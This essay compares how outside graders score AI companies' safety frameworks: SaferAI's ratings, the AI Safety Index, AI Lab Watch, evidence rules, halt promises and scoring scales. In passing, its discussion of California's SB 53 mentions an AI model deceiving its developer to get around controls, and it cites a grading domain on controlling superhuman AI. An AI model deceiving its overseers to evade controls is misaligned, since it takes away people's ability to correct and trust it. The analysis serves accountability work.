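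The ceiling of 54% is three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that low scores could reflect what companies choose to adopt rather than what is feasible. For each provision behind the ceiling, at least one company has put it in writing, so a rival that calls it impractical should explain why. That argument is strongest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and companies can borrow risk committees and audits from banks. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet.

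The ceiling is weaker evidence that a real company could do all of it. Sixteen of the 65 best scores come from outside the five companies that the authors regard as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The authors acknowledge that a company with weaker models can promise a great deal about dangerous capabilities because it may never have to keep those promises. Scoring mistakes also tend to raise the ceiling, because a mark that is too high becomes the ceiling for that criterion, while a mark that is too low usually has no effect.

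### The scorers, and SaferAI's work for G42

One researcher first scored identification, analysis and treatment, while another scored governance. Two more then checked whether all the scores were well justified and consistent across companies, and the group kept working until few disagreements remained.

Unlike the two scorers in the White House study, SaferAI's reviewers started from a colleague's score, and people who start from an existing answer tend to stay near it. SaferAI reports no rate of agreement. Using different first scorers also makes the dimensions harder to compare. Governance has the highest ceiling, but its first scorer was different and may have been more generous.

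For each of the 780 decisions, SaferAI published the score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and, in many cases, advice on how to improve. This commentary runs to over 100,000 words, on little more than 100 pages of frameworks. Readers can use it to catch mistakes. For example, the summary of Google DeepMind praises the number of councils involved in its decisions and names three. Elsewhere in the same study, SaferAI lowered a score because the latest version of the framework no longer names them.

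SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper discloses this several times but does not specify which parts SaferAI worked on.

SaferAI's help with G42's framework raises two concerns. First, the scorers might have favoured a client or partner. The published reasons are some protection against that, because anyone can compare G42's quotations with those of other companies. Second, the framework is likely to contain what SaferAI looks for, so G42 could deserve every point under the rubric and still owe its rank to SaferAI's advice, which publishing reasons doesn't fix. It would have been better to have an outside scorer assess G42 or to leave it out of the ranking.

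Removing G42 barely changes the headline figures, though. The median stays at 18%, and the peer ceiling drops by about 1.5 points, mostly because no other company has a proper risk committee of managers.

### Earlier ratings and later policies

SaferAI had rated companies before, and *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) covered its first ratings for TIME in October 2024. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk. SaferAI graded companies out of 5, and every company was far from the "strong" level above 4, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own account of the method.

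Those ratings drew on everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports that come with new models. The current scores use only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change: a framework is a lasting commitment while a paper may describe something the company did once, large companies publish more and would gain an advantage from that alone, and reports on models vary too much to compare. Anthropic, for instance, gets a zero on the criterion for an open-ended search for unknown risks. It described such a search in 2022, but its framework doesn't mention one, so outsiders can't tell whether it still does this.

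The 2024 and current scores can't show a trend because both the evidence and the scale changed. xAI ranked last in 2024 and eighth of twelve in the current study, but it had no framework in 2024, and the current ranking includes smaller companies.

Anthropic's score is already out of date because it covers version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. Version 3, released in February 2026 after the scoring had closed, removed Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The 2026 revision of the paper mentions the change but does not rescore the company. If Anthropic's 50% on the halt criterion fell to zero and nothing else changed, its total would drop by only 1.6 points, but that would move it from just ahead of OpenAI to just behind.

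## Broad scorecards: the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch

The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch rate how safely a company works overall. The Seoul commitments are only one part of the grade, so a high or low grade doesn't show whether a company kept them. Both schemes also rely more on personal judgement than SaferAI's 65 criteria do. Seven outside experts grade the companies for the index, and one man did all the scoring for AI Lab Watch.

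### Six domains and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework deals with risk |
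| Existential Safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans, safety research |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | The Seoul commitments, reporting of incidents, positions on safety laws |

Adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, adherence would count for one sixtieth of the overall grade. The commitments affect the grade more through Safety Frameworks, which counts for a sixth of it, because the companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

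Some indicators cover actions that have little to do with safety practice and that a careful company could decline to take. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff gather the evidence, and the outside reviewers grade it. In April 2026 the staff sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely disclose, such as their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but xAI, which had answered for the previous edition, did not.

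The staff then filled in a grading sheet for each domain, with a column for each company or group of companies. In the row on biological and chemical weapons, for example, OpenAI's cell lists nine tests and other checks on its GPT-5.5 model, while DeepSeek's reads "Not Mentioned". The sheets also summarise relevant Chinese, European and American state laws as context, but reviewers don't have to grade by them.

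The reviewers received the sheets on 3 June 2026, the last day for new evidence. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well. They give each company one letter grade for the whole domain rather than grading the separate indicators, and they can add reasons if they wish.

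Each domain has a grading scale. For Current Harms, an A means no meaningful safety failures, a C allows occasional moderate failures if the company mostly controls serious harms, and an F means widespread failures. The standards are absolute, so all nine companies could get the same grade.

The institute sets no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much each part counts. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves a B for identifying risks, a C for analysing them, a B for treating them and an F for governance. One counts the four equally and gives the domain a C. The other thinks a framework is worth little if nobody has the authority to enforce it, so they count governance as half the grade and give the domain a D+.

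The institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. The four indicators in Existential Safety therefore together count as much as the ten in Information Sharing.

### Thresholds and halting

The Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its four indicators, and SaferAI also supplied much of the evidence. When assessing thresholds, reviewers therefore consider the same things as SaferAI: a limit for each risk, and paired measures of danger and of safeguards.

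Halting has no indicator of its own. The institute mentions it when explaining that thresholds should be measurable because a company can't otherwise decide consistently when to stop. A reviewer can reward or penalize a halt commitment only through the grade for the whole domain.

The companies' definitions in the sheet specify how much harm counts as a disaster, but not how likely a disaster the company will accept or which test result would make it act. Anthropic now has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in which large-scale harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same figures. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

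For cyberattacks, Meta's framework uses scores on a set of simple challenges to decide which models need harder tests. It discloses no such scores for chemical and biological weapons. A yes-or-no item for each risk would show this difference, but the AI Safety Index gives Meta's whole framework a single C-.

### The Summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute gives the overall results to two decimal places:

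| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety Frameworks grade | Own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

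xAI has published a framework and still ranks below two companies that have none. The main reason is Current Harms, where xAI got an F, partly because users had its Grok model make sexual images of real people, including minors. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- there. Without that domain, the three companies would be about level.

Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and have published no framework, but Z.ai got a D- for Safety Frameworks and Mistral an F. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. That may be reasonable, but an item that strictly required a framework would have given all three companies zero.

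OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just short of 2.3, the value of a C+. (The institute still gives it a C+ in one passage of its text.) If one reviewer had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in a single domain, that would have been about enough to close the gap. The institute had also added two indicators and a panel member since December, so the drop is weak evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

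The panel and SaferAI ranked the five companies with frameworks in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta were swapped. Their scores were far apart, however. SaferAI gave OpenAI's framework 33% and the panel gave it a C+, although both presumably graded the same text, since the framework dates from April 2025. The panel evidently had a lower bar for respectable work than SaferAI, which took its standard from older industries.

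### Four weakened promises to halt

The Future of Life Institute gives this account of the four companies that retreated from their promises to pause:

| Company | The change, as the institute describes it | Safety Frameworks grade | Advice on pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From a promise to pause alone to "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors | B- | Reverse the change |
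| OpenAI | Room to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do | C+ | None |
| Google DeepMind | Pause commitments in earlier versions effectively void | C | Reverse the change |
| Meta | Backsliding, without details | C- | None |

Anthropic made its change in version 3 of the policy, in February 2026. One reviewer judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's framework got the best grade of the nine, because reviewers found it the most detailed on definitions, thresholds and threats. They also gave it credit for having an officer responsible for the policy and outside checks on whether the company follows it.

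So either the panel thought the retreat mattered less than the detail, or it marked Anthropic down for the retreat and would otherwise have given it more than a B-. The published grades fit both explanations.

If every reviewer had lowered Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade by a full letter because of the retreat, the company's overall score would have dropped only from 2.66 to about 2.49, still a C+ and still first place. The retreat made the headline at Axios, but the index counts it in only one of six domains.

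Version 3 also added features that a grader might reward. By its April 2026 revision, Anthropic had committed to a risk report every three to six months that includes how it decided whether to continue development. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. This separation is more candid than a promise the company doubts it would keep, but it means the strictest standards in the document don't bind anyone, including Anthropic.

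OpenAI's change is narrower. The company may adjust its safeguards in response to the risk from other companies' models, but only if this doesn't raise the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and its safeguards remain more protective than the others'. Its framework still calls for a halt to development at the "Critical" level. Grouping this change with Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's hides these limits.

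### The old promise or the current text

A grader can measure a company's framework against a standard of good practice, the company's own earlier version, or the Seoul text. Two invented companies, Lake and Hill, show why the choice matters. Lake has always said in its framework that it will consider pausing if its rivals pause too. Hill promised in 2024 to stop alone if it had to, but in 2026 it replaced that promise with Lake's wording.

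| Compared with | Hill | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice | Weak | Equally weak |
| Its own earlier version | Worse | No change |
| Paragraph IV of the Seoul text | Falls short | Falls short |

If a grader counts only the current text, Hill loses no points for breaking its promise. A promise to halt matters most when halting would hurt the company, and if companies can delete it then without penalty, readers have no reason to believe the next one. But if the grader marks Hill down for the retreat, Hill scores below Lake, which never promised anything, and other companies learn to promise little.

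The index mixes the first two comparisons. Its scales set absolute standards, and its sheets list the current frameworks. But the institute concludes that outsiders should hold companies to their existing promises, above all the promise to pause, regardless of what competitors do. Russell similarly complains on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies have backed away from releasing new systems only with suitable safety measures.

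Reviewers who compare a framework with an earlier version also need a starting date for the comparison. OpenAI's current framework had already been in force for two earlier editions of the index. If reviewers marked it down in both 2025 and 2026, OpenAI lost credit twice for one change, and if they did so only in 2026, the grade fell a year late.

The Seoul text is the fairest standard for these four companies. All of them signed it, and paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do, so a framework that makes the halt depend on competitors falls short whether or not an earlier version was stricter. Anthropic could answer that the preamble lets its approach evolve. The standard doesn't apply to Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed.

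Publishing two marks would be better, one for the quality of the current framework and one for whether the company has strengthened or weakened its promises since the last edition. Anthropic's entry would then be something like "B-, weakened", and a reader who cares mainly about broken promises would not have to search the commentary for them.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) ran AI Lab Watch because he worried that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, collected public information on what they were doing, and scored seven companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

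Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into categories and weighted both by how important he thought they currently were. As in SaferAI's scheme, a criterion's weight and its category's weight together set its share of the total. A company's total could therefore change when he changed his mind about what mattered, even if the company did nothing new.

Stein-Perlman based his categories on what he thought safety requires, which can be far more than the companies promised. In Seoul, they committed to protecting unreleased model weights but did not say against which attackers. He wanted them to be prepared for top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research.

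Another category covers planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that safety turns out to be hard. Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four, including OpenAI, zero. OpenAI shares the index's top grade for Existential Safety, a D+, even though the index's reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three leading companies. The reviewers ranked those three above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers, so the broader grade hides a gap in planning that a separate score shows.

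When Stein-Perlman launched the redesigned site in May 2025, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

Another reader of Stein-Perlman's post, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown but called percentages based on guesswork silly, and asked what 37% was supposed to mean. A score of 26% for planning helps readers see that Google DeepMind was ahead of Anthropic, but it is hard to tell what the missing 74% consists of without reading the criteria. Readers could at least click on a score to see the details behind it.

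Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he left open the possibility of returning or handing it over. No other scorer was in place to take over.

### Speed, breadth and checking

One person can publish an assessment within days. OpenAI published its current framework on 15 April 2025, and three days later Stein-Perlman called it clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate" in his newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*. The AI Safety Index was published about a month after its evidence closed, and the version of Anthropic's policy it graded was at most ten weeks old. Wang and colleagues needed more than seven months for their study of the White House commitments. A panel saves time because each reviewer gives at most 54 grades (nine companies in six domains), whereas SaferAI had to decide on 780 scores.

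Itemised scores are easier to update. If a company deletes a promise, the grader can rescore only the few criteria affected. SaferAI has updated its ratings since its December 2025 study, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Expert judgement is better suited to broad categories. In Current Harms, reviewers had to consider benchmark results, lawsuits over suicides and military contracts together. No obvious formula converts a wrongful-death suit into benchmark points, but a reviewer can weigh them against each other and give a reason. However, the evidence behind a single letter grade is then weighted differently by each reviewer. One may have graded mainly on the lawsuits and another mainly on the benchmarks.

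The index is also harder to check. The institute publishes the grading sheets and survey answers, so a company can show that a fact is wrong. But the company can't tell whether the correction would change its grade, because the reviewers' weights and individual grades are not public. By contrast, under SaferAI's scheme, Google DeepMind can work out that a single disputed criterion may have lowered its score by about five points. The institute could make the index easier to check by publishing the individual grades for each domain without the reviewers' names.

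The two approaches overlap because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in the Safety Frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in the Existential Safety domain. If SaferAI misread a framework, the panel may have repeated the mistake, so the similar ranking of the five companies is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent readings would be.

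## What counts as evidence: drafts, deadlines, silence and conduct

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but Meta got 21% from SaferAI and 5% from AI Lab Watch. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what graders count as evidence. They credited only what a company commits to in its framework, where Meta is fairly explicit. Other graders also consider safety research and model cards.

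The five schemes have these evidence rules:

| Grader | What counts | Latest evidence | If the grader finds nothing | Can companies respond? | Does conduct count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Published policies, and signs that companies follow them | February 2025 | No credit | Yes, by commenting on the grades | Yes, where there is evidence |
| Wang and colleagues | The companies' own publications | 31 December 2024 | 0 | No procedure reported | Only if the company discloses it |
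| Alaga and colleagues | Depends on the method, from published documents to internal records | None set | Left to the grader | Yes, in an audit | Yes, as a sign of whether staff will comply |
| Stelling and colleagues | The framework alone | The version in force when scoring closed | 0% | No procedure reported | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, a company survey and credible press reports | 3 June 2026 | Left to each reviewer | Yes, through the survey | Yes |

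### Who has published a framework

Graders disagree even about the simplest item in any of these schemes, whether a company has published a safety framework. SaferAI lists twelve companies that have published one and six that have not, omitting IBM and Samsung from the twenty signatories.

Both companies did publish something. On 7 February 2025, IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), in which it described how it governs AI and said that its approach "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". The announcement covers IBM's ethical principles, its data management and a developer guide to its Granite models, from data preparation to continuous feedback. It contains no thresholds for severe risks and no promise to halt.

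Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung's staff test each model for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and attack it in an isolated environment to find weaknesses. If they find any, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one. The framework also contains no thresholds and no promise to halt. Samsung's *AI Ethics* presents the framework as fulfilling the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", which is not the name of the commitments the twenty companies signed. It is therefore unclear whether Samsung considers the framework its answer to those commitments.

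In a March 2025 footnote, METR called the IBM and Samsung papers "similar documents" to the twelve frameworks. On its list of policies, however, METR puts the two companies neither with those that have published a framework nor with those that haven't, and describes their papers separately. SaferAI names the same six companies without a framework as METR does. The study of emergency preparedness in China counted eight, which fits if neither the IBM nor the Samsung paper was accepted as a framework.

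The Seoul text supports the stricter count because it requires a framework "focused on severe risks" (AGORA's copy). But a grader who applies that phrase strictly must also reconsider Cohere, which everyone counts as a publisher. According to METR, Cohere's framework focuses on risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and contains only three of METR's nine common elements: protection of model weights, accountability, and a plan for updates. A lenient reader could find three in Samsung's paper as well, since Samsung promises periodic evaluation, has a team to oversee the framework, and updates its processes when laws change. Cohere does discuss weapons and self-replicating models, if only to explain why it leaves them out, and that narrowly justifies treating the two companies differently.

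Drafts complicate the count further. In March 2025, xAI had published only a draft, so the same twenty companies could produce three different totals:

| What counts as publishing | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI safety document | 14 | 6 |
| A framework for severe risks, including drafts | 12 | 8 |
| A final framework for severe risks | 11 | 9 |

Anyone tracking the commitments also has to decide how to treat late publication. An earlier copy of METR's list includes xAI's draft among the published policies but shows nothing for Nvidia, which had joined the twelve companies with published policies by the end of March. SaferAI describes all twelve as having fulfilled their commitment to publish and doesn't separately record whether they met the 10 February deadline, so a company that published a year late would get the same result as one that published on time. This is reasonable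 for a study of what frameworks contain, but a scheme that tests whether companies kept their commitments should also record the publication date, because the deadline was part of what they promised.

Some disagreements may be mistakes. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's framework as published and its implementation as in progress. By July 2026, it listed the framework as not published. SaferAI and METR had already listed Z.ai as not having published a framework in December 2025, and a published framework is unlikely to have disappeared, so the first entry was probably wrong. A link to the document beside each "published" entry would let readers catch such errors.

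### Three dates at xAI

xAI's February draft had something that many final frameworks lack, which was a set of numerical thresholds tied to public benchmarks. METR credited xAI with capability thresholds on the strength of it, although xAI had written only that such thresholds "could be used". METR found no conditions in the draft for halting either development or deployment.

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow through, because xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They also report, citing AI Lab Watch, that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft framework. xAI published its final framework in August without those thresholds.

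xAI could reply that in July it had no final framework to break. That is a weak defence. The Seoul deadline had passed five months earlier, and xAI had missed its own later deadline as well. If graders accept the excuse, a company can avoid every commitment by leaving its framework in draft. It would be better to hold a company to its draft from the day the final version is due.

Suppose that each scheme had graded xAI at all three dates. Its evidence rule would have led to roughly these results:

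| Evidence rule from | February: draft | July: Grok 4 | August: final framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Falls short of the pledge (its actual verdict) | The grade could drop, since conduct counts | Credit for publishing, but perhaps a lower mark for thresholds |
| Wang and colleagues | One point each for a framework and for thresholds, if drafts count | Zero for reporting evaluations, unless xAI published them elsewhere | One point for a framework, zero for specific capability thresholds |
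| Alaga and colleagues | Some credit for credibility | A lower grade for compliance | A lower grade for credibility |
| Stelling and colleagues | Credit for the thresholds | No change | Less credit for thresholds |
| Future of Life Institute | Some credit under Safety Frameworks | Probably a lower grade for Risk Assessment | Each reviewer decides how much the lost thresholds matter |

A grader who reads only the August framework will not learn that xAI once had stricter limits or that a model had already crossed one of them. A grader who uses only xAI's own publications might spot the deletion by comparing the two versions, but would have to ignore AI Lab Watch's comparison of Grok 4 with the draft. To see the whole sequence, someone has to keep the old draft and check it against the model's test results. Even that doesn't prove why xAI removed the thresholds. The company may have decided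 that the benchmarks were poor measures of danger, which would be a good reason to drop them and one it could easily publish.

### Frameworks only, or everything in public

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents. It later narrowed its evidence to companies' frameworks, and the case of xAI shows what the ratings lost as a result. SaferAI gave three reasons for the change, some stronger than others.

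Companies can revise their frameworks so often that a score for one version is out of date within weeks. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from February to May 2026, followed by version 3.4.

The second problem is that large companies gain an advantage by publishing more. A grader can reduce this advantage by assessing every company on the same types of document, such as the framework and the model card for its most capable model.

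The third is that model cards vary too much in depth, even within one company, to be scored consistently. That is a valid objection to a detailed scale, but a grader can still check whether a card exists, which was enough for Grok 4.

Narrowing the evidence also doesn't settle which document counts as the framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its existing policy. SaferAI scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. The Future of Life Institute used both, drawing on the newer document for information such as how Anthropic will report serious incidents under Californian and European rules. A company with two frameworks could score higher or lower depending on which one the grader uses.

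Stelling and colleagues accept that their rule can underrate a company that does more than it publishes and overrate one that does less. They respond to the first problem by saying that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly. They look to independent audits and penalties, such as the fines in California's SB 53, to address the second. Reading only the framework is still the best rule for the narrower question of what a company has committed to do.

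### Press reports and leaks

Wang and colleagues accepted a wider range of documents than SaferAI, but only information that a company had itself disclosed deliberately and directly. This excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue that the rule is fairer because companies can control their scores by deciding what to publish. It also prevents companies that journalists watch closely from scoring worse merely because they receive more scrutiny.

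The drawback is that nearly all the evidence comes from the company being scored, which has the most to gain from a good score. Companies rarely report their own broken commitments. If a newspaper obtained internal emails showing that a company had skipped its safety tests, the company would still keep its point as long as it had reported completing them.

In the case of Meta's whistleblowing policy, evidence from documents conflicts with evidence from conduct. The Future of Life Institute says the policy scores reasonably well on paper, but that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A grader limited to Meta's own documents would probably see only the policy.

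When graders use press reports, a grade can depend on something nobody has confirmed. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab. Asked about the company's possible role in such a strike, its chief executive said he didn't know how the system had been used. The Future of Life Institute also concedes that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it. A sensible compromise would be to accept press reports, show each one to the company before grading, and record whether the company confirmed it, denied it or did not reply.

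### When a company is silent

A survey can reveal work that a search of public documents would miss, but the answers are the companies' own accounts of themselves. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check on the White House commitments in which a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had kept their promises, and six replied.

xAI's entry in the index shows how much an answer can matter. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute described xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", and gave the company's survey response as the source. xAI didn't answer the next survey. In July 2026 the entry for the Seoul commitments was only that implementation was in progress. Possibly xAI had done less than it claimed, or the institute had simply lost its source. The entry doesn't settle which.

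Answering can also hurt a company. On notifying governments about serious incidents, OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body. xAI's cell reads "No information found". The two companies may have the same policy, but only OpenAI has admitted to a gap. If reviewers treat that admission as worse than silence, companies will learn not to answer. A scheme should at least not give a company more credit for silence than for admitting a gap.

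The same row has identical text for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which describes Chinese regulations but not what any of the three companies has done. The regulations require providers to remove illegal content and report it to the authorities, but the institute notes that these rules do not directly concern catastrophic risks. The text helps explain why a Chinese company might not publish a separate policy, but it is weak evidence that a particular company reports anything, because a legal requirement doesn't show whether a company complies with it.

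### When a framework has legal force

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them for violating it. A grader can deny a point to a company that is silent about its evidence, but under SB 53 the burden of proof is on the state, which would have to show that the company did something its framework rules out or failed to do something it requires.

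Of the two invented companies with different halt promises, South has made a better promise than North but taken on much more legal risk, because a violation would be easier to prove. South promised that its chief safety officer would stop all work if a model passed a certain virology test before the security measures were in place. To prove a violation, an investigator would need the test result, the date the security measures were ready, and a record of work done in between. North promised not to develop or deploy a model if it "cannot" keep the risk below its thresholds. An investigator would have to establish what those thresholds meant and then show that no mitigation could have kept the risk below them.

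The same conflict affects ordinary wording. A company that changes "will" to "may" loses points with SaferAI but becomes harder to fine. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, and regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide. Company lawyers may well disagree. Graders should expect frameworks to become vaguer as penalties approach, unless the law also specifies how precise they must be.

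Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have legal duties under the EU's AI Act, and they can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Office can therefore judge both the framework and whether the company follows it, and it can see documents that the public can't. Mistral has signed the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute, but has published no framework. If its models fall under the systemic-risk duties, the AI Office should receive a framework from a company that public graders score as having none. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

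Both sets of rules also cover incidents, where it is often hard to establish what a company knew and when. According to the institute's summary, SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A company could be slow to conclude that this has happened and then claim that it discovered the incident only recently. New York's RAISE Act makes this harder because its 72-hour deadline also starts when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion.

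The Code of Practice requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and to keep the records for at least five years. Outside graders lack this evidence. The Code also requires signatories to monitor press reports, research papers and incident databases for problems with their models, so a company can't ignore a newspaper story just because the facts didn't come from the company itself.

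Not every broken expectation would be a violation. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released Grok 4. If it had been, and if a final framework had firmly promised to publish evaluation results with each release, the missing model card would have made a fairly simple case, since the promise, the release date and the absence of the results would all be public. If the framework had said only that xAI "may" publish results, there would probably be no case. A fine for violating a framework also does not obviously deter a company from rewriting it first. The retreats from pause commitments that the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 were changes to the promises themselves. A grader can mark a company down for such a change, but an investigator would have to prove that the company broke the old promise while it still applied.

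## Binary items, maturity scales and letter grades

After deciding which documents count, a grader has to turn them into scores, and the hard cases are promises a company has only partly kept. Depending on the rubric, the same partly kept promise can receive a zero, a "partial", 25% or a D. The company's overall grade then depends on how the grader combines the scores and where she sets the cutoffs between letter grades.

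### One passage on four scales

Here is a passage on thresholds from the framework of River, an invented company:

> We will not release a model without extra safeguards if it gives beginners substantial help in making a dangerous virus. We check this before every release with a set of laboratory questions. We are also working on a threshold for cyberattacks.

River names two severe risks but has a threshold for only one of them, and "substantial help" is vague.

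| Scale | River's score | What the score records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary item: "Does the framework set a threshold for each severe risk it names?" | 0 | At least one threshold is missing | The threshold and the test that River does have |
| The Midas Project's three verdicts | Partial | River has done some of the work | How much, and which part |
| SaferAI's seven steps | 25% | River has made a start, with few details | Whether the vague wording or the missing threshold cost more |
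| GovAI's six tiers | D for credibility | The thresholds leave major room for improvement, and the effort falls short of the stakes | The same, and whether the content or the effort was the bigger problem |

The 25% and the D are judgement calls, and another grader could defend 50% and a C. SaferAI would also score the passage on several criteria, but a single score is enough for this comparison.

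Suppose River rewrites its first sentence: "We will not release a model without extra safeguards if it answers 60% of our laboratory questions correctly, which is the average score of the trained virologists we tested." An outsider with the test results could now tell whether a model had reached the threshold. River still gets a 0 on the binary item because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. Both drafts would get a 1 on a more lenient item ("Does the framework set at least one threshold?"). The Midas verdict probably stays at partial. Only SaferAI's steps and GovAI's tiers are fine enough for the change to raise River's score, perhaps to 50% and a C.

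### Splitting the yes-or-no item

A grader who prefers binary items can recover the difference by asking more questions:

| Item | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a threshold for biological weapons? | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a threshold for cyberattacks? | 0 | 0 |
| Could two evaluators with the same test results agree on whether a model had reached the biological threshold? | 0 | 1 |
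| Does River give a reason for where that threshold lies? | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25% | 75% |

The four items work much like a maturity scale, except that a reader can see where each point came from. But by choosing the items, the grader has also set the weights, perhaps without noticing. If she also asks the last two questions about cyberattacks, there are six items, and River's second draft drops from 75% to 50% although its text hasn't changed.

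Stelling and colleagues could combine binary items with their seven-step scale. Each of their criteria already comes with a checklist of elements that a framework should contain, but scorers rate the criterion as a whole. Publishing a tick or a cross for each element beside the percentage would show a company what separates its 25% from a 50%.

### "Partially" or "moderately"

River's first draft could get either 25% ("partially") or 50% ("moderately") on SaferAI's scale. It has some structure, since it includes a threshold and a test before every release, but it gives almost no detail on either. Rereading the draft won't settle the score, because the scorers disagree about the scale.

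Yes-or-no items usually leave less room for such disputes, but each dispute affects the score more. Two graders who disagree on a binary item are 100 points apart, whereas "partially" and "moderately" are 25 points apart. In the White House study, the two scorers disagreed on about 24% of their decisions, so their average gap was about 24 points per item. If two graders on a seven-step scale disagreed on half of the criteria, about twice as often, but always by a single step of 25 points, their average gap would be 12.5 points. So graders can agree less often on a maturity scale and still have closer totals.

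Some of these gaps between two graders cancel out over dozens of items, because each grader is stricter than the other on some of them. The gaps do not cancel out if one grader is stricter throughout.

The percentages attached to the steps are another choice. Suppose one framework scores 75% on its first criterion and 0% on its second, while another scores 25% on both. The first framework averages 37.5% and the other 25%. If the seven steps were evenly spaced from 0 to 100%, both would average 33%. SaferAI says it spaced the steps unevenly because the ends of the scale need more precision. That is a reason to have more steps there, but it doesn't establish that "well addressed" is worth three times as much as "partially addressed".

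### How often graders agree

The simplest agreement statistic is the share of decisions on which two graders gave the same score. Its weakness is that graders sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

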